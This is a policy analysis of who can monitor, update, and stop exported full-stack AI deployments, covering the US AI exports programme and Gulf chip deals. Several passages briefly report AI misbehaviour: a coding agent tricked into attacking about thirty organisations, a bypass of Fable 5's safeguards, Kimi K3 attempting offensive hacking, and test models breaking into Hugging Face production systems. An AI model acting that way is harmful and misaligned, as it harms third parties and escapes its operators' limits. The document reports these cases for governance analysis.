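# What safety obligations should travel with exported full-stack AI deployments

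## What is exported, and who controls it afterwards

A full-stack AI package contains everything a customer needs to run AI: chips and data centre equipment, data services, trained models, security measures and finished applications. One company can sell the whole package, or several can supply it together. In *Promoting the Stack*, the research group IAPS gives the hypothetical example of a data centre in a foreign country that uses a model from OpenAI, cloud services from Microsoft and chips from NVIDIA. Governments have begun to promote such sales. The United States created a programme for them by executive order in July 2025. According to IAPS, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that foreign governments often struggle to navigate American companies' offerings, while Chinese companies sell turnkey packages.

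After installation, several parties have some control over the system. The importing state has authority over the site, and the exporting state, which backed or licensed the sale, has authority over the vendors that made the system. The vendors may still run parts of it remotely, while an operator runs the data centre day to day. A duty to notice or stop harm is of little use if it falls on a party that cannot see the harm or access the system, so the first step is to establish what each party can do.

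### The layers

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a US package to cover five layers. The first layer includes both chips and cloud services, which differ greatly in how they can be controlled.

A chip maker loses most of its control over a chip once it is delivered. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no remote off-switch and should not have one. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for data centre operators. The software sends readings on power use, temperature and errors to an NVIDIA-hosted portal, and it cannot change a chip's settings. The readings could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible,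 Report Says* (2026). A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. The American chip industry's association called this "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him they could do it. In November 2026 the Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

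A chip's location does not show what the chip is being used for. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must run Huawei's software on it, whereas an AI chip will run almost any model its owner loads.

The data centre operator is far better placed, because it can see which customers hold accounts and how much computing they use, and it can close an account or cut the power. Governments can also exert control through the operator. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and a separate claim over its own companies wherever they work, so a data centre in one country with an operator from another can fall under both governments. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens, using public reports on 775 existing and planned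 data centre projects outside the United States. It counts a company as the operator if it ran the facility or provided its cloud services, but not if it only lent money or supplied hardware. US companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of value was 56%. The figures are rough, since the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, but they still show that a data centre's location is a poor guide to who controls it.

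Data services are the pipelines that collect, label and feed information to a model. Whoever runs them can read the records passing through, change what the model receives, or stop the flow. The buyer often starts with firm control of these services and loses some of it later. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes how continuous updates, retraining on users' feedback and connections to outside services can gradually introduce foreign dependence into a model that began as purely national.

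Control of an exported model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. While they stay on the vendor's servers, the vendor can read requests, replace the model overnight or withdraw it. Once they are on the buyer's machines, the buyer can do all of this, and the vendor would need the buyer's help.

The security layer covers logins, logs and some of the model protections, meaning the refusal training, filters and misuse monitoring that limit what a model will do. Different parties may control this layer and the model. Rack2Cloud, a cloud engineering commentary site, traces a request through a system that looks fully local. A foreign login provider verifies the user, and a vendor's routing service may choose the model. The model runs on the buyer's hardware, but a filter may then check its answer against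 rules held in a vendor's cloud, and an outside monitoring service receives a record of the exchange. Any of those companies could interrupt the service, and some could read part of the traffic.

Applications are the layer closest to the end use, or what people do with the system. A model vendor sees the text of a question about a patient or a suspect, but the company that supplies the hospital or police software may also know who asked, whom the question was about, and what happened next. If that company sells the software as an online service, it can suspend one office without cutting off the rest of the country, but it usually cannot do so when the customer holds an installed copy.

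### Four arrangements

Exporters can put these layers together in many ways, but four arrangements mark out the range.

In a vendor-run cloud region, a cloud company from, say, the United States or China builds or leases data centres in the importing country and operates them itself. Local customers rent computing power and models from the vendor. The vendor controls the machines, accounts and software, although its contracts may forbid it from reading the data customers store.

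When a local data centre uses a model the vendor hosts, a domestic company, possibly state-owned, runs the building and the applications and sends requests to the model, which the foreign vendor still controls. The vendor sees the requests but may know little about who is making them, because its customer is the local operator.

Events in June 2026 showed how much control a vendor keeps when it hosts the model. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Access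 returned on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. A buyer with its own data centre would have lost only the model and could have run another on the same chips.

At a disconnected site, the vendor installs the weights in a facility with no external network connection. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to want this. The vendor knows what it delivered, but afterwards it learns only what the operator chooses to report. Someone has to physically bring any update into the facility, with the operator's consent.

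Finally, the buyer can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is a large recent example. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test by British and American government institutes in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. It completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. A developer that learns of such a weakness can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded. A vendor may still be involved, because the buyer can pay a company to install, secure and support the model.

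The table gives the usual position in each arrangement. A contract can narrow it, and special hardware or software can sometimes widen it.

| Arrangement | What vendors can see | What vendors can change | What vendors can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region run by the vendor | Accounts, computing use and, where contracts allow, content | Machines, software, filters and models | Any customer, or the whole region |
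| Local data centre, vendor-hosted model | Requests to the model, but often not who sent them | The model and its filters | The model, but not the chips |
| Disconnected site with weights inside | What the operator reports | Nothing without the operator's consent | Normally nothing |
| Open weights run by the buyer | Nothing, unless the buyer hires a support company | Later versions, which the buyer may ignore | Nothing |

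Exporters and buyers tend to pull in opposite directions along this range. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends US-operated cloud services for countries that are not close allies, for both commercial and national security reasons. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, argues that the American programme's success may depend on how it answers buyers' demands for sovereignty. The June shutdown gave those buyers a new argument for independence, but each step they take towards it also leaves the exporter less able to monitor the deployment or shut it down.

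### Diversion, misuse and failure

Diversion occurs when an item, or access to it, reaches an unauthorised party. The familiar case is a smuggled chip, but access can also be diverted without any object crossing a border. In June, the US government said it feared that Anthropic's models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

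Misuse occurs when an authorised party uses the item for a forbidden or harmful purpose. Suppose a police force buys a system to sort case files and uses it to compile dossiers on journalists. Every user has a valid login and every chip is at its declared location, so a location check would not detect the misuse.

One event can raise both problems. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, after persuading the model that it was doing defensive security testing. If the group gained access under a false identity, the access was diverted, and better identity checks might have kept the group out. A properly approved customer giving the same instructions would have passed those checks, and only someone monitoring how the customer used the model could have caught the misuse.

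In a failure, the system causes harm that no user intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced protections in a test environment it believed was isolated, had broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this wording shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the protections and did not isolate the test properly. The same concern applies to exports, because calling an event a failure means only that the user intended no harm, and the developer or the operator may still have been careless. At a disconnected site, for instance, isolation is the operator's job.

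IAPS expects full-stack packages to lower the first two risks, because running only American models on American chips, for applications the parties named in advance, leaves far less opportunity for diversion or forbidden uses. That seems right as long as the chips run only those models and applications. A vendor that runs the data centre can enforce that limit. In the other three arrangements, the operator can load a different model onto the same chips, and someone has to check that it keeps its promise to stick to the agreed uses.

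### Four duties

Answering for misuse means investigating credible reports of it, stopping it, and bearing the consequences, which may be a penalty, a lost contract or compensation to the people harmed. A company may be able to investigate and stop misuse without having a legal duty to bear the consequences.

Monitoring means collecting evidence about the system and having someone examine it. The operator knows where the chips are, whoever manages the accounts knows who the users are, and whoever runs the model can see the requests. Monitoring also reduces the customer's privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to bypass the model's protections, and it admits that this policy has caused real problems with customers. A foreign ministry or a health service could well refuse such a condition. Existing export rules do not settle how to monitor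 exported systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on verifying end use and detecting diversion after the sale, but provide no means of doing either.

Incident response covers containing the damage, telling the people and authorities affected, and restoring a safe service. The cause may be unrelated to the model. For example, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East in March 2026.

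Updating means replacing a model, its filters or the surrounding software after installation. It also requires deciding who may insist on the change or refuse it. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new filter against the bypass that had prompted the government's order. The filter blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, and every user received it at once because Anthropic hosts the model. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An update can therefore make a system safer but less useful to the buyer, so an operator that can delay it has a reason to do so. Some importing states would also struggle to judge an update. *Sovereign AI* finds that India, for example, lacks a coordinated way of governing model updates and the behaviour of models in use.

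### Licences, checks and state backing

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules for chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses. Many exports need no licence, but BIS can also impose the requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in the June order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. A re-export takes an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country. Both are commonly called retransfers.

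These terms originally applied to physical objects, and they fit hosted models badly. An essay for the Harvard Law Review treats it as unsettled whether anything is exported when someone abroad queries a model hosted on an American server.

An end-use condition limits what the recipient may do with an item, such as by ruling out military use or resale. In end-use monitoring, the exporting state checks after delivery where the item is and how its holder secures or uses it. A government can impose end-use conditions without doing any monitoring. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is and who owns it, before and during the service. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a US bill that would let BIS treat remote use of computing power as an export. If BIS then wrote such rules, cloud companies would have to verify both their buyers and the end users behind them. A KYC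 check mainly guards against diversion, since an approved customer passes it regardless of what it plans to do.

A deal can be "state-backed" in one or more of four senses, each of which gives a government a different kind of control over it. The lightest is promotion, such as official introductions to foreign buyers, and the government can do little afterwards except stop promoting. Another is help with licensing. A licence by itself only permits a sale, but the American programme also offers its chosen packages priority in licence review, without promising approval. Governments can also attach conditions to any licence.

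Finance can bind for longer, because a lender can set terms that last as long as the loan. A request for information in the Federal Register in October 2025 listed loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance among the available tools. According to IAPS figures from that year, the US Export–Import Bank could have up to $135 billion in loans outstanding and had used $34.1 billion of that.

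The fourth sense concerns the buyer, which may be state-owned. Richardson and colleagues found similar numbers of projects under private, public and mixed ownership, and nearly all the supercomputers were public or mixed. State ownership particularly complicates the duty to answer for misuse, because the authority that would ordinarily investigate a complaint may belong to the same government that owns the data centre and gave the instructions.

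## The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program offers its chosen packages promotion, priority in licence reviews and help finding finance. A package can win this support before it has a buyer, a site or a known use. The US government can therefore use the selection process to settle early who will be accountable for misuse, monitoring, incident response and updates.

### From executive order to first packages

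President Trump set up the programme in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". One of its aims, quoted by the news site CyberScoop, is to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The Secretary of Commerce chooses the export packages after consulting the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) required proposals to explain at a high level who would build, own and operate the data centres, specify the federal help companies wanted, and comply with export controls and end-user policies.

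In March the Department of Commerce (2026) called for proposals from consortia of companies, which could apply from 1 April to 30 June. This round was for "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that offer all five layers to foreign customers in general. Each team had to name at least one target country or region but did not need a buyer. When Commerce approves a proposal, it "designates" the package, which then joins a list that US officials present to foreign governments and companies. Buyers may order the whole package or only some of its layers.

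Companies filed 78 applications to the program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as the department had expected. Commerce had planned to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, so the last applicants could have expected an answer by late September. It announced the first 33 selected packages on 16 November. Nineteen companies lead these packages, some leading several. They include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Selection brings government support but no export contract.

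Salesforce, the business software company, leads another group. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on the company's own cloud, with AI agents that use models from both Salesforce and other developers. The buyer therefore depends on more than one company for safe models. Salesforce could suspend a customer's account, but the developer of an outside model would normally have to fix any dangerous flaw in it.

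By November the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, though the new wording did not change what it covers. Since autumn 2026, official US documents have used "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what they used to call AI. The International Trade Administration's web page for the National AI Center, which receives the programme's applications, is titled *National SI Center* (2026), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls advanced AI chips SI semiconductors.

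On 30 November Commerce opened a second route, for "on-demand" consortia that companies form to pursue a single deal. In April it had left the detailed rules for this route to later notices or guidance. An on-demand consortium needs to cover only the layers that its deal requires, according to the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page. The applicant knows its buyer, and usually the site and purpose too, so Commerce could ask it to name who will monitor the system and who will update it. But a group that sells only chips and servers might have no security layer to describe unless Commerce asks for one.

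### What applicants must provide

An "anchor member" leads each pre-set consortium. It must be an American company that has no foreign parent, has sold abroad and can deliver in several countries. The International Trade Administration gives it three jobs: submitting the proposal, describing the package's security measures and acting as the single point of contact for the programme. None of these makes the anchor answerable to the buyer or responsible for what the other members do after installation.

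A consortium does not need a specific legal form. If a foreign hospital finds that its new system is leaking patient records, there may be no joint company to call or sue, and the anchor may have supplied only one layer. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, sells cybersecurity, and Snowflake sells data services.

The largest supplier of each layer, by value, must be a member of the consortium. Applicants must also describe the next two largest suppliers of hardware, data services and applications, but not of models or security. Local implementation partners install, integrate and maintain the system in the importing state. Applicants must identify partners outside the consortium only if this is necessary to calculate the American share of the hardware, though they may choose to describe others. Yet these partners may be the first to notice a problem, and a vendor may need their help to install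 an update.

Commerce is much more exact about ownership. It excludes companies based in a "country of concern", as the 2026 defence authorisation act defines the term, and companies that such a country or its nationals control. The ban extends to subcontractors and local partners, including some whose names Commerce may not have. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model, and Commerce looks for the same American share in the value of the hardware. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" may supply most of the hardware, or the model, for its home country. If it supplies the model, the developer would be under the importing state's authority, which could make it harder for the United States to demand a change.

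An open-weight model from another country can also qualify if an American company handles its deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. Models from countries of concern do not qualify, which rules out Chinese models such as Kimi K3. These rules reduce the chance that a hostile government controls a supplier, but they do not limit what a friendly buyer does with the system.

Applicants must explain at a high level who will build, own, operate, deliver and support the package. Commerce added "deliver" and "support" to the 2025 list, and support would usually include updates and incident response. But an applicant can meet this requirement by naming a company, without stating how long the support will last or what it will include.

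Applicants must also describe the package's privacy and security measures, and the cybersecurity standards those measures would meet. Commerce gives as examples the Cybersecurity Framework and a set of baseline controls, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It also accepts comparable foreign standards. The NIST framework covers detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks, so a package that follows it should come with some plan for incidents. But the framework is designed to manage cybersecurity risks, and it would do little to help citizens if a ministry used the system to track them unlawfully.

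The last major requirement concerns export controls. Applicants must describe their compliance programme and list any items, destinations, uses or users that might raise legal problems. Since a pre-set consortium may not yet know its customers, Commerce accepts preliminary information that leaves out the end user, so it can designate a package before anyone has checked who will use it. Designation does not guarantee an export licence, finance or any particular form of advocacy.

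### What the call leaves out

Commerce does not require any test of the model itself. An applicant need not show how much the model could help someone hack a power grid or build a weapon, how well its protections resist attempts to bypass them, or how reliably it works in the languages of the target market. The published criteria concern ownership, national security, cybersecurity and the aims of the executive order. But Commerce describes the packages on its menu as "vetted", which a foreign ministry could reasonably take to mean that the US government had checked the models for safety.

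Officials could still raise misuse during their review, because they consider each proposal's "national security posture", which includes end uses and end users. But Commerce does not list forbidden uses, and it does not ask who would investigate a complaint or who could suspend the customer. A company reading the call cannot tell what standard it would have to meet.

An applicant also does not have to explain who will examine the system's logs after installation, or who will check that the chips are still running the agreed models. This gap weakens the IAPS argument that full-stack exports leave less opportunity for misuse. The consortium has to offer the full stack, but a buyer, such as a government, is free to take only the chips and cloud equipment and install its own model.

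The call also has no rule on reporting incidents to the buyer, Commerce or other consortia. One company may belong to several consortia, so a flaw in a popular model could affect packages in several countries. If one package's anchor found the flaw, the programme would not require it to warn the other consortia. Members that followed the NIST framework would probably have procedures for sharing such information, but Commerce treats alignment with cybersecurity standards as one of four considerations, with no fixed weight.

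The closest thing to an update commitment is the requirement that an American company provide security and support for a foreign open-weight model. Commerce set no equivalent requirement for closed models, perhaps because it expected their developers to host and update them. That expectation is reasonable in a cloud region that the vendor runs, but not at a disconnected site, which the call does not rule out.

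Commerce gave itself few formal means of following up. If it learns that American content makes up less than 51% of the hardware, it may ask the consortium for adjustments. Commerce set out no similar step for a serious security failure or a case of misuse, and no procedure for withdrawing a designation. Officials could stop promoting the package, since they never promised to promote it in any specific way. The consortium might then lose future sales, but systems already installed would keep running.

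Some applicants may have offered more than Commerce asked for, such as results from their own safety tests. Foreign buyers may not see this extra material, because Commerce intends to protect confidential business information in the proposals.

### The case for a light design

Many of these omissions are easier to defend if a designated package is seen as a catalogue entry. A consortium cannot say who will monitor a police database in a country where it has no customer. Update terms that suit a hospital renting a hosted model would be useless to an army with a disconnected data centre. On this view, Commerce is right to check the suppliers first and leave the remaining duties to the licence and contract for each sale. The call fits this approach, since every resulting transaction must comply with US export rules and any licence conditions.

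There is also a case for speed. Fogel called the competition with China "a race America has to win", and even critics of the programme accept much of the reasoning. Winter-Levy and Tawil, in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), describe a Chinese effort to become the default supplier in Southeast Asia, Latin America and other contested markets. China lacks the chips to offer equally advanced packages, but it can combine the chips it does export with wider infrastructure and state backing that American companies struggle to match. Winter-Levy and Tawil fear a repeat of the 5G rollout, when Chinese equipment became embedded in networks across the developing world. If a long list of safety conditions delayed American offers, some buyers might sign with a Chinese supplier instead, and the United States would have no say over how those systems were run.

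Leaving the duties until later works only if licences and contracts then impose them. A licence can do so where the law requires one, as it does for advanced chips bound for Gulf states, but many exports need no licence. The November 2026 chip rule, for example, added a licence requirement for five countries but exempted chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, provided they meet certain reporting requirements. A chip licence is also better suited to conditions on where the chips are and who uses them than to a promise to keep a model up to date.

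Contracts can cover all four duties, but they mainly protect the parties that sign them. A health ministry would probably negotiate hard for prompt updates and a quick response to faults. A security service that wants to track journalists has no reason to ask for misuse monitoring, and a vendor that wants the sale has little reason to insist on it.

Some duties do not depend on the buyer. Commerce required every applicant to describe its cybersecurity measures without knowing where the system would go. A company could just as easily have stated how long it supports its models, how customers should report a fault, and whom it would tell about a serious one.

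### Disagreement about the programme's purpose

William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary in charge of the programme, said at its launch that it would help build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values", according to the Department of Commerce. The programme is also meant to increase American companies' sales. These aims can conflict, because the easiest sales may be in countries that already buy American technology.

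Winter-Levy and Tawil expect the programme to claim credit mostly for deals that companies would have made anyway, and this is their main worry. They complain that Commerce named no priority countries, left "national interest" undefined and explained its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. The first project marketed as part of the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already has plenty of American suppliers. Salesforce may be a similar case, since it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

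This criticism somewhat understates the direction Commerce gave applicants. Commerce told them that a proposal would generally be stronger if demand already existed and American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. That is close to the "additionality" test that Winter-Levy and Tawil propose, a test of whether federal support changes the outcome. But it is only a preference, and Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market.

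Winter-Levy and Tawil want Commerce to publish a list of priority markets and require each company to identify the specific obstacle blocking a deal. They would either give the pre-set route a clear strategy or put more effort into on-demand deals. When the US government initiates a deal, officials would put the foreign partner's needs in a written brief, American companies would compete to meet them, and the partner would choose the winner. Because it makes the choice, the partner could ask for update rights or prompt notice of incidents before committing to a supplier.

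They would also make federal support conditional on customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. These conditions would help mainly against diversion and outside attacks, and much less against misuse by an approved customer.

That risk matters more if the programme concentrates on large "swing states" that might choose either American or Chinese technology. The United States is likely to have less influence over how these governments use a system than over how a close ally does, and they may also be the least willing to accept monitoring. Just Security recounts that France put its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and years of controversy followed over whether the US government could access the data. France eventually switched to a domestic supplier. A clause that let American officials see how a foreign ministry used its AI system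 would invite the same objection.

IFP prefers US-operated cloud services for countries that are not close allies. These would make monitoring easier, but they would also create the kind of dependence that swing states are trying to avoid. Commerce has not chosen between these positions. It lets each consortium propose an operator, and a package controlled solely by a foreign government can win the same designation as one run by an American company.

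Closer supervision would also require more officials. In July, staff at the Commerce and State Departments were already warning that they had too few people for their growing work in commercial diplomacy, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. The call makes the National AI Center responsible for receiving and coordinating proposals but assigns no office to follow the packages after installation.

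## Chip agreements with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The United States has made more specific arrangements for chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In each country, a company with close ties to the government can buy advanced American chips, and BIS has promised to check that it meets security conditions. American officials mainly worry about China. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* explains that they have long feared China could get American technology through the Gulf. The conditions made public so far reflect that fear and would do much more to prevent diversion than to stop a buyer from misusing its own chips.

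### The deals

In October 2025 the US government approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In November it allowed two state-linked companies, G42 and Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and Humain is an AI company backed by the Saudi government.

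Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not publish. BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements when Commerce announced the approvals, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

These first sales were small compared with what the buyers want. Business Recorder put the price of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips, so each approval covered about 7% of that number. Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 NVIDIA chips, and it wants to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI.

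G42's largest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that it is building for OpenAI (G42, 2025). Oracle, Cisco, NVIDIA and SoftBank are partners, and the cluster will be part of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that the first NVIDIA chips had reached the country. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still expected to start running before the end of the year.

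Qatar's agreement came on 23 November 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, the national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks. BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", but Commerce gave no further detail.

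The UAE agreement reportedly has a similar split. According to a letter from House Oversight Democrats, 100,000 of a total of 500,000 chips would go directly to G42. American companies would therefore receive most of the chips in both countries. The US government has direct authority over those companies, and they can suspend customers themselves. The government has much less control over G42 or QAI, so the conditions on the state-linked buyers matter most.

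### From licences to a list

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring a licence for many chip exports to the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the exempt recipients as the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces; G42 and its affiliate Core42; and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, and government ownership alone does not exempt a company.

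Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, advise exporters to check that the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. Squire Patton Boggs, in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, points out that BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries but expressly kept the old licence requirement for unlisted recipients. So BIS relies more on its judgement of particular organisations than on its trust in the country.

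This makes it less clear what binds G42 now. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, but the July rule contains no security or reporting conditions for chips exported without one. The conditions on G42's 2025 approval presumably still apply to the chips it bought under it. For later shipments, BIS would have to rely on an unpublished agreement, G42's promises or the threat of removing G42 from the list.

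That threat is somewhat credible because the approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. If the two have not become U.S. companies by then, they must apply again, and BIS can consider their compliance record. The rule does not define "become U.S. companies". Moving their headquarters or legal home to the United States would probably give Washington authority over the companies themselves, which would last longer than its control over any one shipment.

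In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change by citing the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing "diversion and misuse". In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), members of Congress complained that Commerce had offered no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen. House Oversight Democrats say that US intelligence agencies had raised concerns about G42's ties to Huawei and to Chinese military and intelligence bodies.

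Senator Elizabeth Warren also raised a conflict of interest. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites reports that UAE entities tied to the country's top intelligence official put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Whatever the motives, the possible conflict matters for monitoring because officials who find a violation need political leaders willing to act on it.

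### How the monitoring works

Most of the public detail comes from G42, which calls its security system the Regulated Technology Environment. The company says it developed the system under the guidance of the US and UAE governments, and that the system follows the principles of a NIST catalogue of security controls.

Semafor reported in 2025 that G42 physically secures its data centres and builds them with hardware from Western countries only, to prevent hidden Chinese access. It keeps the computing equipment physically separate from systems such as cameras and cooling, because an attacker could otherwise reach the servers through a poorly protected camera.

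G42 then controls physical and network access to the sites. It screens workers, visitors and customers, using the KYC check for customers, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. Anyone who passes can access only the systems they are authorised to use.

Once a customer is using the chips, G42 logs activity and watches for anomalies. Semafor describes readings that show changes in computing use, which might reveal that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This is the only publicly described measure that covers what a customer is doing as well as who the customer is, and it works only for very large jobs. A customer running a finished model to sort through intercepted messages might use no more computing power than an ordinary business.

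G42 wants to add a "Common Operating Picture", a shared record that would let American officials track the chips without waiting for a report. G42 describes two main parts. One would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, much like the location checks proposed in Congress. The other would use cryptography to track the chips' work down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

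G42 has not explained how the tracking would work. Cryptographic signatures can generally show that nobody has altered a record since it was created, and they can tie a job to a particular account. But they cannot show that the person behind the account gave their real name, or that the job was harmless.

It is also unclear how much of this exists. In its November 2025 announcement, G42 wrote as though the two countries had already developed a common operating picture, but its later, fuller description covers what the company "intends" to build. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, updated after the July rule, says G42 is "piloting" the system and that it gives "US partners" a live view. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, calls it "a voluntary framework". If it is voluntary, G42 could presumably narrow or end the arrangement without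 breaking a rule, though it would risk its place on the list.

BIS provides the outside check. Its export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities, and it has promised to monitor compliance in all three countries. It has not published how often it will inspect, what data it will receive or what would count as a violation. Staffing may also be a problem. According to the headline of The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026), the head of BIS had called its enforcement understaffed, and in July Warren pressed the Commerce Department for details of staff cuts.

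| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Locked sites, separate networks and staff screening | Running at G42, by its own account | Theft, tampering and entry by barred people |
| KYC checks | Running at G42; required in Qatar | A barred company, if the check uncovers who owns the customer |
| Logs and readings of computing use | Running at G42 | Unusual access and very large training runs |
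| Live view of chip locations for US partners | G42 is piloting it | Chips that leave their declared site |
| Cryptographic tracking of workloads | Part of the same pilot | Work by an account without authorisation |
| BIS monitoring | Promised in all three countries; methods unpublished | Depends on BIS's access and staff |

Much less is public about how Humain and QAI will meet their conditions. Commerce says Qatar's requirements resemble those in earlier deals in the region, so G42's system may show what Commerce expects. But G42 began building its system years before Humain or QAI won approval.

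### What the checks would catch

Suppose a Chinese AI developer sets up a company in a third country and uses it to rent computing time from G42. The chips never move, so a location check would not detect the problem. The KYC check might trace the company to its Chinese owner. If it didn't, a sudden large training run could still draw attention, and investigators could use the logs to see what the customer had done. A November 2026 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres to examine customers' ownership for links to countries of concern.

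Know-your-customer (KYC) checks will probably become more important for controlling who uses G42's chips as the company grows. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible UAE export, so many customers could be abroad. The July rule does not specifically address people who rent time on the chips. If they counted as end users, G42 could serve only organisations on the list, which would rule out most of the business Xiao describes. If they do not count, the list limits who can hold the chips, while other rules and G42's own screening limit who can use them.

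Suppose a Gulf interior ministry uses properly delivered chips to search phone records for the contacts of government critics. Every check in the table could work as designed and still not flag this use. Cryptographic tracking would show only that the ministry and the job it ran were authorised.

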